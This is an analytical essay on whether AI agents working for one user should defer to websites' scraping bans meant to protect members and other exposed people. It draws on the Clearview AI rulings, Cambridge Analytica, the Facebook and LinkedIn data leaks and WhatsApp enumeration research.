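# Scraping bans that protect a site's other users, and what an AI agent owes those users

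## An agent's user, a site's members and a ban on scraping

Scraping is the automated extraction of data from web pages. Facebook, LinkedIn, X and many smaller sites ban it in their terms of service or through technical checks. For most of the web's history, these scraping bans affected software run by search engines, researchers and data brokers. They now also affect AI agents, a newer kind of software that browses, reads and acts on websites to carry out one person's request. When someone wants to find a plumber or look into a landlord, the agent opens the pages that the person would otherwise have opened by hand. Some of those pages contain information about other people, and some belong to sites that forbid automated visits. The cases that gave the harvesting of personal data a bad reputation, above all Clearview AI and Cambridge Analytica, involved companies that gathered data on millions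 of people, so it is not obvious how far their lessons apply to an agent working for one person.

### The parties

The user is the person the agent works for. The platform is the company that runs the website and writes its rules, and the members are the people who have accounts or post there. The user may also be a member. LinkedIn's *User Agreement* (2024) similarly distinguishes "Members", who have registered, from "Visitors", who browse without registering, and applies its rules to both.

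Exposed people are those whose personal data the agent would collect. Personal data is any information, public or not, that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Many exposed people are members, but not all. A wedding photograph on a member's page may show a dozen guests, several of whom have never had an account. A post about a mother's dementia contains the mother's personal data. People who have never had an account never accepted the platform's terms, have no privacy settings to change and may not know that the page exists.

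Only some of these parties can give the agent orders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions the model should give weight to, from non-principals, whose instructions it need not follow but whose interests may still count. The principals are the developer, any business that deploys the agent, and the user. Similarly, a courier takes orders from his firm and its customer, not from the manager or residents of the apartment block he delivers to, but he still ought not to wake the residents at midnight. If the manager has put up a sign against deliveries, the courier must decide how to respond to it, but it is not an order from his employer. An agent meets a scraping ban as text on a page or as a blocked request, and under Anthropic's rules the model should treat text on a page as information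 to take into account, not as a command.

The platform and the exposed people are both non-principals, but their complaints differ. The platform owns the service, sets the terms of access, and often has the user's promise to follow them. LinkedIn, for example, treats anyone who uses its site as having agreed to its terms. The platform can also block the agent, suspend the user's account or go to court. The exposed people's claim rests on the fact that the data is about them. They have no agreement with the user, will rarely learn that the agent visited, and have few ways to object. LinkedIn's agreement rules out third-party beneficiaries, which on its face means that only LinkedIn, and not the member whose profile someone copied, can enforce the promise not to scrape. A licence from LinkedIn would settle the company's complaint, but the member's would remain.

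### What a ban looks like and what it shields

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) describe scraping as the use of automated tools to extract and store information from publicly available web services. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the EU body that brings together national privacy regulators. Its guidelines are a consultation draft about organisations that collect training data for AI models, so they apply to one person's agent only by analogy. An agent that opens a single profile and tells its user the person's job title has extracted information but may not have stored any. Platforms' rules tend to apply whether or not anything is stored. Facebook's *Automated Data Collection* (2025) quotes a term that forbids anyone without permission to "access or collect data from our Products using automated means", whether or not they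 are logged in. Under that wording, a single automated look at a single page is a breach.

A ban can take several forms. Terms of service are a contract. In the United States, according to *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, a study of scraping clauses on social media sites, contract law largely defines the relationship between a site and its users, who accept the terms by clicking a button. A robots.txt file lists the pages that a site's owner wants automated visitors to leave alone. The technical standard for these files, the *Robots Exclusion Protocol* from the internet standards body IETF, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a person should be able to solve and software should fail. A login page does not mention automation, but it limits the audience to people with accounts, and an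 agent that logs in with its user's password is relying on an account that the user opened by accepting the terms.

AI developers disagree on whether robots.txt applies to an agent acting on a user's request, so the same rule on a forum can stop one company's agent but not another's. OpenAI tells site owners that the rules "may not apply" when a ChatGPT user's question prompts the visit. Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a user requested the fetch, and Perplexity takes the same position as OpenAI. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file, including the one that fetches pages for users, according to PPC Land's *15 of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs TollBit finds*.

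Bans also differ in what they protect. Robots.txt began as a way to protect server capacity. *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a set of IETF slides, traces it to 1994, when the webmaster Martijn Koster came up with the idea after crawlers had overwhelmed his site. Other bans protect revenue, by keeping visitors in front of advertisements or by making companies pay for data, and others protect copyright. An agent that visits slowly does no harm to a server, payment can make up for lost revenue, and the copyright holder's permission resolves the copyright complaint. A ban that protects members is different in kind because none of these measures helps a woman whose ex-husband's agent is reading her page.

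Platforms seldom write a separate ban for each purpose. LinkedIn's list of nineteen "Don'ts" had separate entries on excessive load, covering up advertisements, resale of data and copyright, but its entry on scraping forbade software that copies "the Services, including profiles and other data", which includes job advertisements and training videos as well as members' profiles. TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023) reports that X went further in terms that took effect in September 2023, prohibiting scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent. A ban this broad protects the company's servers, income and members all at once, and an agent cannot tell from the wording which of them a given visit would harm.

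Sites give their reasons for a scraping ban separately from the rule itself, if they give any. In the guidance around its rule, Facebook argues that getting round its protections does not fit people's expectations of privacy. Sarah Wight, a vice president in LinkedIn's legal department, made a similar case in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data*. She wrote that the company does not permit people to scrape personal data and use it "in ways our members have not agreed to". Privacy reasons like these may be sincere, or they may be pretexts for bans that have another purpose. A sincere reason may also be convenient for the company.

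A ban covers only the platform's own site, but much of the harm to exposed people comes from aggregation, which combines scattered facts about a person into a profile that reveals more than any one of them. Suppose a running club lists a woman among the finishers of its Tuesday evening races, her employer's website shows her photograph, and a neighbour has posted a picture of her at her front door beside the house number. Each fact is fairly harmless alone, but a stranger who knows only her name can combine them to work out where she lives and which evening she is likely to be out. The EDPB warns that collecting personal data in bulk can give the collector a very detailed picture of people, whether or not the collector intended it. An agent that answers a question by searching a dozen sites can produce such a picture of one person without taking much from any of them, and no single platform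 can notice.

### Four requests

The arguments over scraping bans are easier to judge against particular cases. In each of the following, the platform's terms forbid automated collection.

A woman has a date on Thursday with a man she has never met. He has told her his name, his job and the city he lives in. She asks her agent to look him up on a social network that bans automation and tell her whether he is who he says he is. The agent would need to open one profile, perhaps two if the name is common, and compare the photographs and employer with what she already has. His friends and relatives appear in some of the photographs.

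A recruiter asks an AI agent for a spreadsheet of the job histories and contact details of 5,000 members of a professional network. A trade in this kind of data already exists. In October 2025, LinkedIn sued ProAPIs, accusing it of creating millions of fake accounts to scrape profiles. According to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn's War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter* (2025), the company allegedly advertised software that could handle hundreds of requests a second and sold the data for thousands of dollars a month. At a hundred profiles a second, scraping the recruiter's list would take fifty seconds. LinkedIn also claimed, in a filing quoted in the article, that one fake account can sometimes scrape hundreds of profiles or more, so 5,000 profiles would take very roughly ten or twenty such accounts. The recruiter is asking for a small commercial scrape, much smaller than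 what ProAPIs allegedly sold but still far more than anyone would copy by hand.

*The anonymous critic.* An anonymous account has publicly criticised a man, and he asks his agent who is behind it. He is asking for re-identification, which means working out who is behind anonymous data or an anonymous account. The agent would compare the account's posting times, phrasing and passing mentions of a town or workplace with what other people have written under their own names. The EDPB draft specifically names this risk, noting that people may censor themselves if an AI model, especially one with web search, could identify those who meant to speak anonymously. The man may want to sue for defamation, reply or get even, and the agent can't tell which from the request. The agent may also name the wrong person, who would then be held responsible for something somebody else wrote.

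A patient who has started a new drug asks an agent to summarise the side effects people report in a public support forum. She doesn't need names. The agent would read hundreds of posts, in which many members describe their own illnesses and some describe a child's or a husband's. EU law puts health data in a special category, and the European Data Protection Board reminds organisations that they may not process such data without a specific exemption.

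| Request | Scale | Sensitivity | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date check | One man, and whoever else is on his page | Mostly ordinary facts, though a profile can show a marriage, a religion or a child's school | She already has a name; the agent tests whether it fits |
| Recruiter's list | 5,000 members | Low for a job title, higher for a private phone number | A name on every row |
| Anonymous critic | One writer, though the search may pass through many people's accounts | Depends on why the writer stayed anonymous; the answer can cost a job or worse | The whole purpose of the request |
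| Support forum | Hundreds of posts | High, because the subject is illness | None in the summary, though the agent sees account names as it reads |

The platform's terms don't distinguish between requests by scale, sensitivity or whether they identify anyone, though these can vary separately. The recruiter's request is the largest but covers some of the most mundane facts. The patient's request involves the most intimate material but identifies nobody, unless the agent quotes a distinctive sentence that a search engine could trace to its writer. The man with the critic wants a single fact about one person, and almost everything the agent would use to find it is trivial by itself.

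### The question and three positions

There are three views on whether an agent working for one person should defer to a scraping ban because the people whose data would be collected have no say in the agent's instructions. One is that it should, because the ban is the closest thing the site's members have to a refusal of their own, and the agent should treat it as theirs. Another is that the ban mainly expresses the platform's own interest and deserves only as much weight as that interest does. The third is that the agent should judge each request by how it would affect the people exposed, so it might refuse to scrape a site that has no ban or agree to scrape one that does.

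## Clearview AI, Cambridge Analytica and the large profile leaks

People who hold any of these three views tend to cite the same few scandals. Clearview AI copied photographs of faces from sites that forbade it. Cambridge Analytica's data came through an interface that Facebook had built for app developers, though the case is often listed with Clearview as a scraping scandal. In the largest leak of Facebook records, collectors abused a feature meant to help people find their friends. The method matters because deferring to a ban can only protect people from collection that the ban covers.

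### How Clearview turns a photograph into a search result

Clearview is a New York company that sells face searches, mainly to police. Hoan Ton-That, an Australian software developer, and Richard Schwartz, a former adviser to the New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, founded it in 2017. A detective can upload a still from a shop's security camera and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to the web pages they came from.

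*Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (Iyer, 2026), a unanimous judgment of the province's Court of Appeal, explains how the company builds its database. A crawler, a program that moves from page to page by itself, looks for human faces on publicly accessible sites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. When it finds one, it copies the picture along with the page's title, link and description. Other software then measures the face and converts the measurements into a vector, or list of numbers. Two pictures of the same woman taken years apart should produce vectors that are closer to each other than to a stranger's. Clearview keeps the picture, the page details and the vector indefinitely.

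A search puts the client's picture through the same measurement and compares the resulting vector with the stored ones. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), a UK tribunal ruling, describes the result as a report of highly similar images with other related data. Clearview doesn't need to know anyone's name, because the linked page will often include it, along with an employer, a town or a list of friends. This is aggregation that uses the face to join facts together, so it can connect a woman's profiles even if she uses a different name on every site.

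Keeping one's own accounts private helps little. El Espectador's *Clearview AI* points out that the police could still identify someone with locked accounts from a group photograph that somebody else had posted. They could also identify wedding guests who have never had an account.

Clearview's database held about three billion images when the company came to public attention in 2020 and 30 billion by 2023. The company now claims more than 100 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Houston-area police withdraw proposed $288K Clearview AI facial recognition contract*. That is roughly twelve pictures for every person alive, though they must be spread very unevenly.

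A wrong match can do serious harm. Angela Lipps of Tennessee is suing over her arrest after a North Dakota investigation that used Clearview. According to Biometric Update, she alleges that she was wrongly identified and held for six months. Clearview AI has described its results as leads that need supporting evidence, so investigators who relied on the match alone may share the blame in a case like hers. A correct match can also hurt people if the person searching wants to find a protester or a former partner.

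Clearview did not always limit its service to police. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the billionaire John Catsimatidis had seen his daughter at a restaurant with a man he didn't know, asked a waiter to photograph the man, and used Clearview to identify him. Much like the woman with a date on Thursday, he was asking about one stranger, but his answer came from an existing database of billions of images.

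### The platforms' letters

The New York Times first described Clearview's business in January 2020. Within weeks, Twitter, Google, YouTube, Facebook and LinkedIn had sent the company cease-and-desist letters, formal demands to stop that have no force unless the sender sues. None of the five appears to have sued. Iyer records that Canadian privacy commissioners who investigated Clearview that year found it had kept collecting faces after receiving the letters. Clearview's database grew tenfold in the next three years.

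Ton-That answered the platforms that the pictures were public. He told CBS News in February 2020 that Clearview had a First Amendment right to public information, and he compared the company to Google, which also copies and indexes other people's pages. Clearview still emphasises in its press releases that its images come from "public-only web sources". It also told the Canadian commissioners that any harm to the people searched for came from the police, not from Clearview.

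The comparison with Google is partly fair. A search engine also copies pages without asking the people shown on them, and most people are glad that search engines exist. But Google's ordinary web search requires a name or other words, while Clearview's starts from a face, which a stranger can photograph in the street. In August 2021, an Illinois judge rejected Clearview's free speech defence when the company asked her to dismiss a case against it. She accepted that Clearview's activity involved speech, but held that the state could still require consent before a company extracts a faceprint from a photograph.

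A photograph can also be public without the consent of everyone in it. Someone who posts a picture of a birthday party has chosen to show it to the world, but the other people at the table have not. Clearview's crawler can't distinguish the person who posted the picture from the others in it, and the company's defence that the pictures are public ignores the difference.

### The European fines

The regulators had more power than the platforms, at least on paper. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, companies need a legal basis to process personal data, even if it is public, and stricter rules apply to biometric data used to identify someone. Four EU regulators and the UK regulator concluded that Clearview had broken these rules.

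| Regulator | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, early 2022 | €20 million | No sign of payment |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in the courts |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | No sign of payment |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order, also with no sign of payment |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | No sign of payment; the regulator threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

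Clearview's EU fines total about €96 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that it had ignored the EU authorities. Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no place of business or customers in the EU. It called the Dutch decision unenforceable, which may be true in practice, since European regulators have no Clearview office to raid or bank account to freeze. The Dutch regulator responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

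The UK is the exception because Clearview appealed there instead of ignoring the fine. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice ordering it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had.

Clearview won the first round in October 2023, when the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. 11KBW, the barristers' chambers that supplied counsel for both sides, describes the ruling in *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. The tribunal accepted that the law could reach a foreign company like Clearview. But it thought Clearview's work for its clients, which were foreign police and security bodies, fell outside the kinds of activity the law covers.

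The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves. Clearview is a private company, and the exclusion does not cover it just because its customers are governments. The tribunal also had to decide whether Clearview's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour, which would bring a company established abroad within the law. It held that monitoring need not involve a human watching anyone, and that automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use can be enough.

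*The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, reports that the tribunal drew a comparison with CCTV, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, even if nobody ever looks at the tape. The tribunal also noted that the pictures could reveal a lot about people's behaviour, such as whether they were drinking, smoking, holding money or attending a match.

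The Upper Tribunal decided only that the Commissioner had the power to fine Clearview, although Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* reported that the ruling restored the fine. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Before that could happen, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission on 19 December 2025 to appeal the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal.

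That hearing opened on 19 October 2026, and the court has not yet ruled. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three issues, mostly as described by Privacy International, a charity arguing against the company. They are whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work is sufficiently related to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states puts it outside the law's scope. Privacy International argues that the appeal fails at once if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people.

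Clearview argues that it only supplies a tool, and that the law applies to companies that do the monitoring themselves. It also told the court that the deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Its lawyer said it had 236 clients, all police, military or other law enforcement and national security bodies. More than four years after the Commissioner fined Clearview, no UK court has decided whether copying those photographs was lawful.

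### The American settlements

The strongest law in the United States was Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting a scan of their face and lets individuals sue violators themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the act in 2020 on behalf of groups that included survivors of domestic violence and undocumented immigrants, who had particular reason to fear being found.

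The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never again to give most private companies and individuals in the US access to its face database. It also agreed not to sell to police or other public bodies in Illinois for five years, and to let Illinois residents opt out of search results. It kept its main market, police and government agencies outside Illinois. In March 2026, IRS criminal investigators bought a $63,000 subscription, as Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* reports.

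A separate group of lawsuits ended in an unusual settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview, which the lawyers valued at about $52 million. The class received a stake because Clearview said it didn't have the cash to compensate everyone whose face it had taken. A federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement in March 2025 over the objections of 22 state attorneys general, who pointed out that it did not stop Clearview from collecting faces. It also gave people who had complained about the database a financial interest in its success.

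The Illinois litigation also produced evidence that Clearview could leave people out if it had to. Iyer recounts that the company agreed in that litigation to take steps to stop acquiring Illinois residents' faces and to block searches of the ones it already had. When the British Columbia commissioner asked for something similar, Clearview said it couldn't do it, without explaining why.

### When is a photograph publicly available?

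The Canadian cases address Clearview's main defence most directly. Canadian privacy law generally requires consent to collect personal information, with an exception for some "publicly available" information. In February 2021, the federal privacy commissioner and those of British Columbia, Alberta and Québec jointly reported that the exception did not cover what Clearview was doing. Clearview had already left the Canadian market, but it refused to stop collecting Canadians' faces or to delete those it had. The provincial commissioners then ordered it to do both, and Clearview challenged the orders in court.

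British Columbia's regulation on publicly available information gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples. Clearview argued that a public social media page was also a publication, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2026. Justice Iyer reasoned that a newspaper's content comes mainly from its authors, while a social network's comes mainly from its users. The commissioners had also said that people keep some control over what they post on social media. A member can take down a photograph she regrets or limit it to friends, but the copy remains in Clearview's database. She would have very little control over her posts if everything visible online counted as published.

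The court also upheld the finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for the collection. People had posted their pictures for social or professional reasons unrelated to police searches. The searches could harm them, and most of them would never be involved in a crime. The commissioners also noted that Clearview had taken the pictures from third parties, some of which had complained that this was unauthorised. The platforms' objections were therefore one consideration among several, but the legal duty was to get consent from the people in the pictures.

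Iyer limited the ruling. Clearview had warned that the province's law would apply to anyone in the world who collected one photograph of one British Columbian. She replied that the case was about systematic collection for commercial use, not the "incidental touching" of somebody's public data. That leaves some room for smaller collectors, but she was discussing whether the province's law could apply to a foreign company, not when consent is necessary.

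In 2025 an Alberta court had agreed that the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" was reasonable, according to Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta*. But Torkin Manes' *2025 Wrapped* (2026) reports that the court also found parts of the province's law unconstitutional, because they unjustifiably limited freedom of expression by restricting the collection of public information. The judge worried, among other things, that a consent rule broad enough to cover Clearview would also cover ordinary search engines. The British Columbia court did not settle this point. It held that the commissioner did not need to consult the constitution when the regulation's wording was clear.

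*Scraping The Surface* (Davidson and Ariganello, 2026) found no decision yet on Clearview's challenge in Québec. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling. In early June, the court's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) listed no decision on that request.

### Cambridge Analytica

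Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for Republican campaigns in the United States. It got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, who had collected it through an app with Facebook's permission, not by scraping.

Facebook had opened its platform to outside developers years earlier. Their apps could request data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program get information from another. When a member installed an app, a screen listed the data it requested and the member clicked to agree. Until 2014, this could include information about the member's friends, such as their birthdays, home towns and the pages they had liked. Facebook didn't show the friends this screen. They could block the sharing through a setting that controlled what other people's apps could see, but sharing was on by default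 and few people knew about the setting.

Kogan's app, *thisisyourdigitallife*, was a personality quiz. He recruited people through survey companies, which paid them a few dollars to take it and connect their Facebook accounts. About 300,000 people installed the app. Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million people might have reached Cambridge Analytica, or about 290 for each installer. Canada's privacy commissioner counted 272 people who had installed the app and more than 621,000 friends whose data it could have disclosed, so over 99.9% of the Canadians exposed had never installed it.

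Facebook's terms at the time prohibited automated collection without its permission, but Kogan had permission. Other rules allowed developers to use friends' data only to improve the app for the person who had installed it, and barred them from selling the data or passing it to data brokers. Kogan broke these rules after collecting the data, when he gave it to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, which used it to predict the personalities of American voters.

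Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop giving apps data about their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. In May 2014 it turned down Kogan's request for wider permissions under its new review process, though his app kept its old access during the transition. The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data. Facebook then asked Kogan and the company to confirm that they had deleted it, and accepted their assurances. It did not tell the people affected until 2018, after Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, had taken the story to the press.

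Facebook received most of the penalties. The UK Information Commissioner fined it £500,000 in October 2018, the most the law then allowed, partly because it had let developers take data about people who had not installed their apps. Facebook paid after a settlement in which it admitted no liability. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission, in a case that also covered other privacy failures, and $100 million to the securities regulator for misleading investors about the risk of misuse. It later paid $725 million to settle a class action by its American users. Cambridge Analytica closed in May 2018.

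Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that Facebook had failed to get meaningful consent from users or their friends. Iyer notes that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in 2025 to hear Facebook's appeal.

The data's effect on elections is much less certain than its reputation suggests. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in October 2020 after an investigation in which her office seized Cambridge Analytica's servers. She found that the company had combined the Facebook data with commercial data about American voters, but that its methods were mostly well known and used widely available technology. Some of its staff had doubted the accuracy of the predictions. She also found that it had not been involved in the UK's Brexit referendum, beyond some early enquiries with the UK Independence Party. The investigation established that tens of millions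 of people lost control of their information to a political consultancy they had never heard of, but not that the profiles changed many votes.

### Half a billion Facebook phone numbers

In April 2021, someone posted the records of 533 million Facebook users on a hacking forum for free. The records covered users in 106 countries and paired phone numbers with names and, in many cases, a location, birth date or employer. Facebook said that scrapers had collected the data before September 2019 without breaking into its systems.

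The scrapers had used contact lookup, a common feature of social apps. Normally, a new member uploads the phone's address book, and the app shows which contacts already have accounts. The scrapers instead uploaded enormous lists of made-up numbers, and Facebook returned the matching profile whenever a number belonged to a member. This technique, called enumeration, works because phone numbers are short enough for a computer to try a large share of them.

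The members had given Facebook their phone numbers, but many had not shown them on their profiles. One setting controlled who could see a member's number, and another controlled who could find the member's profile by searching for the number. The second was set to "everyone" by default, so a stranger could find out whose number it was even if the member had hidden it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates Facebook's parent company Meta in the EU, fined Meta €265 million in November 2022 for failing to build data protection into these features and their default settings. Facebook had a ban on scraping throughout, but the regulator was concerned with how easily anyone could get the data despite the ban.

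Nobody has shown how much harm the leak caused. A name attached to a working phone number is useful to a fraudster, and many people reported more spam calls and suspicious texts afterwards, but they could rarely prove that a given call came from this leak and not another. German courts therefore disagreed on whether members could get compensation without showing that anyone had misused their data. In the case that settled the matter, a regional court had awarded a man €250, and the appeal court in Cologne had given him nothing.

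On 18 November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control over personal data is itself damage under the GDPR. The claimant did not have to show that anyone had misused the data, or even that he had suffered particular anxiety about it. The court sent the case back and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for the loss of control alone. The leak included data on about six million people in Germany. If each of them had sued and won that amount, Meta would have owed about €600 million, more than twice the Irish fine.

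### LinkedIn and WhatsApp

In June 2021, a seller offered what he said were records of 700 million LinkedIn members, more than 90% of the membership at the time. He was asking about $5,000 for a copy and told the BBC that he had spent several months collecting the records "for fun". The sample he posted included names, job histories, email addresses and phone numbers. The size of the full collection is uncertain. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked, later added to its database a set of about 400 million LinkedIn records containing some 125 million distinct email addresses.

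LinkedIn, which had spent years in court trying to stop the analytics company hiQ from scraping public profiles, said this was not a data breach. It had found that the data came from LinkedIn and other websites and that no private member data had been exposed. Much like Clearview in its defence, LinkedIn treated information as less of a concern once it was public. But its answer leaves out aggregation, which here put people's phone numbers next to their job histories. No specific fraud has been reliably traced to this collection, so the documented harm is mostly the risk of more convincing scams.

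In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2025) at the University of Vienna tested whether enumeration still worked six years after the scraping of Facebook. WhatsApp has to show users which of their contacts use the service, so the researchers generated possible phone numbers for every country and checked which ones were registered. They checked more than 100 million numbers an hour without WhatsApp effectively stopping them. They found 3.5 billion active accounts, probably the largest collection of its kind publicly described.

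For each account, the researchers could see whatever its owner had left visible to everyone. About 57% had a public profile picture, and 29% had public text in the "about" field, which some people used to mention their religion, politics or employer. The researchers ran face detection on a sample of the North American profile pictures and found a recognisable face in about two thirds. An attacker could have used these pictures to build a directory for looking up people's phone numbers by their faces. Nearly half of the numbers in the 2021 Facebook leak were still active on WhatsApp, so old leaks remain partly useful for years.

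The researchers reported the weakness to Meta and deleted the data. Meta tightened its limits by October 2025 and said it had found no evidence that anyone had abused the method. No victims are known, but abuse could have exposed people who used WhatsApp despite a government ban. The researchers found 2.3 million accounts in China and 1.6 million in Myanmar, which both ban WhatsApp and where having an account could get someone into trouble.

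### What the bans did and did not do

A written ban did not stop any of these collections. Clearview carried on after five letters, and the people who enumerated Facebook's phone numbers had presumably never intended to follow its terms. These collectors had already decided to ignore the rules, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how useful a ban is when the visitor is willing to comply. If Clearview's crawler had obeyed bans, its database would have lacked most of the pictures it took from the major social networks. It would still have had pictures from news sites and police mugshot pages, which can expose people just as badly.

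Deferring to the platform would have made no difference in the Cambridge Analytica case, because Facebook had approved the app's access. An agent that took this approval as a sign that the members agreed would have been wrong about nearly all of the 87 million people. The phone number leaks are an intermediate case, because Facebook's terms forbade scraping but its own lookup feature provided the data. In both cases, the company had rules restricting developers and scrapers but ran features that made the collection easy. Those features also helped it attract apps and new members, which may be why it was slow to restrict them.

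The people exposed had agreed to very little of this. Some people in Clearview's database had no account on the site where their picture appeared. Kogan's app took data from its users' friends, who were Facebook members but had never seen its permission screen. The members whose numbers leaked had accepted Facebook's terms, and many had hidden their numbers, but they had left unchanged a setting they probably didn't know about. When regulators and courts acted for these people, they relied mainly on privacy laws that protect people whether or not they have an account, rather than on the platforms' terms. Those laws also led to most of the penalties, although a company abroad can go for years without paying them, as Clearview has.

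## The case for treating the ban as the members' own refusal

Anyone who wants an agent to defer to scraping bans has to explain why a company's rule should count as its members' refusal. The argument has four steps:

1. The people whose data the agent would collect cannot tell it to stop.
2. They posted on sites whose rules kept automated visitors out.
3. The platform is the only party that can refuse for all of them at once, and its ban does so.
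4. An agent that ignores the ban therefore overrides people who never had a say in its instructions.

This argument appeals to fairness. The woman who asks the agent about her date chose the task, and she can ask for more or call it off. The man she is asking about can do none of these things, but he did join a site that forbids automated collection. That may be the closest thing to an objection from him that the agent ever sees.

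### People who cannot answer

People whose data is exposed rarely learn of an agent's visit, and the EDPB notes that even those who expect scraping have trouble protecting their data from it. It suggests that organisations let people opt out before collection starts. That might work with a few large AI developers, but nobody can write in advance to every stranger whose agent might look them up.

Lawsuits over scraping tend to leave out the users whose data is scraped. The best known is between LinkedIn and hiQ, which sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, filed a brief in 2017. It complained that "users", meaning LinkedIn's members, "are not represented in this proceeding", as quoted in MediaPost's *Privacy Group Sides Against Scraper In Battle Over LinkedIn Users' Data*. According to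 EPIC's summary of the case, *LinkedIn Corp. v. hiQ Labs, Inc*, EPIC sided with neither company but asked the appeal court to overturn an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. In 2020 EPIC told the Supreme Court again that users were not represented.

*The Great Scrape*, by the American privacy scholars Solove and Hartzog (2025), describes the same gap across decades of litigation. Most of the cases are between companies, and courts decide them under property, contract or computer-hacking law. Many of the legal claims are open only to the site's operator, so members depend on the platform to notice a scraper, block it and sue.

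Members do have some say beforehand. EPIC's summary lists LinkedIn's privacy settings, which let members hide a profile completely or show it to their connections, a wider network, all members or anyone on the web. But these settings only control which people can see a profile, so a woman who wants employers to find hers but doesn't want software to copy it has no setting for that. She could write "no bots" at the top of the page, and a well-designed agent ought to take that into account, but few people would think of it. Guests who appear in somebody else's wedding photograph can't add such a note to the page where it's posted.

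So exposed people mostly cannot speak to the agent. The exception is a member who left her profile open when she could have hidden it, because that choice indicates something about which human readers she will accept.

### What a public post permits

The obvious objection to the second step is that these people posted in public. In the hiQ case, Judge Marsha Berzon wrote in 2019 that members with public profiles "quite evidently intend them to be accessed by others" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *LinkedIn loses appeal against company that scrapes member data*, 2019). In a later ruling, the court again gave little weight to members' expectation of privacy in those profiles, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit okays web scraping in LinkedIn v hiQ again*.

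Solove and Hartzog think arguments like this rely too heavily on the word "public", which has several meanings. It can describe how many people know something or could easily find it out. It can also mean that an authority has declared something open to everyone, as a legislature does with court records. Or it can mean "not private", in which case calling a profile public assumes what is in dispute. Other customers in a pharmacy can see what a man takes off the shelf, so his shopping is public in one sense, but nobody has declared it available for any use. A LinkedIn profile is much easier to see, but that doesn't mean its owner agreed to every use of it.

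Their main reason for protecting public information is obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is hard to find, notice or keep. People take the rubbish out in their pyjamas because hardly anyone is likely to see them, and they talk on buses because the stranger in the next seat will soon forget what they said. They would behave differently if a camera recorded them and somebody could search the recordings by name.

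The US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in 1989. Journalists had asked for the FBI's compiled criminal records on individuals, arguing that no privacy was left to protect because the entries were already public. The Court disagreed because it saw a "vast difference" between a single computerised summary and records that someone would have to find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country. The case concerned what the government must disclose, so it does not bind a scraper, but it shows that the effort of finding information can be part of what keeps it private.

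An agent removes that effort. If the recruiter spent one minute on each of his 5,000 profiles, the list would take him about 83 hours, or two working weeks, and he would probably settle for a shorter list. The anonymous critic depends on obscurity even more. The clues to who he is may all be in plain view, and he is protected because nobody has the patience to compare them.

People also have less choice about being visible than the word "posted" suggests. EPIC's explainer *Web Scraping* gives the examples of professionals who need to be on LinkedIn, students who follow campus events on Instagram, and people whose friends need to find the right account to pay on Venmo. A nurse who joins LinkedIn because every recruiter in her city uses it has agreed to be found by recruiters, but it isn't clear that she has agreed to anything else.

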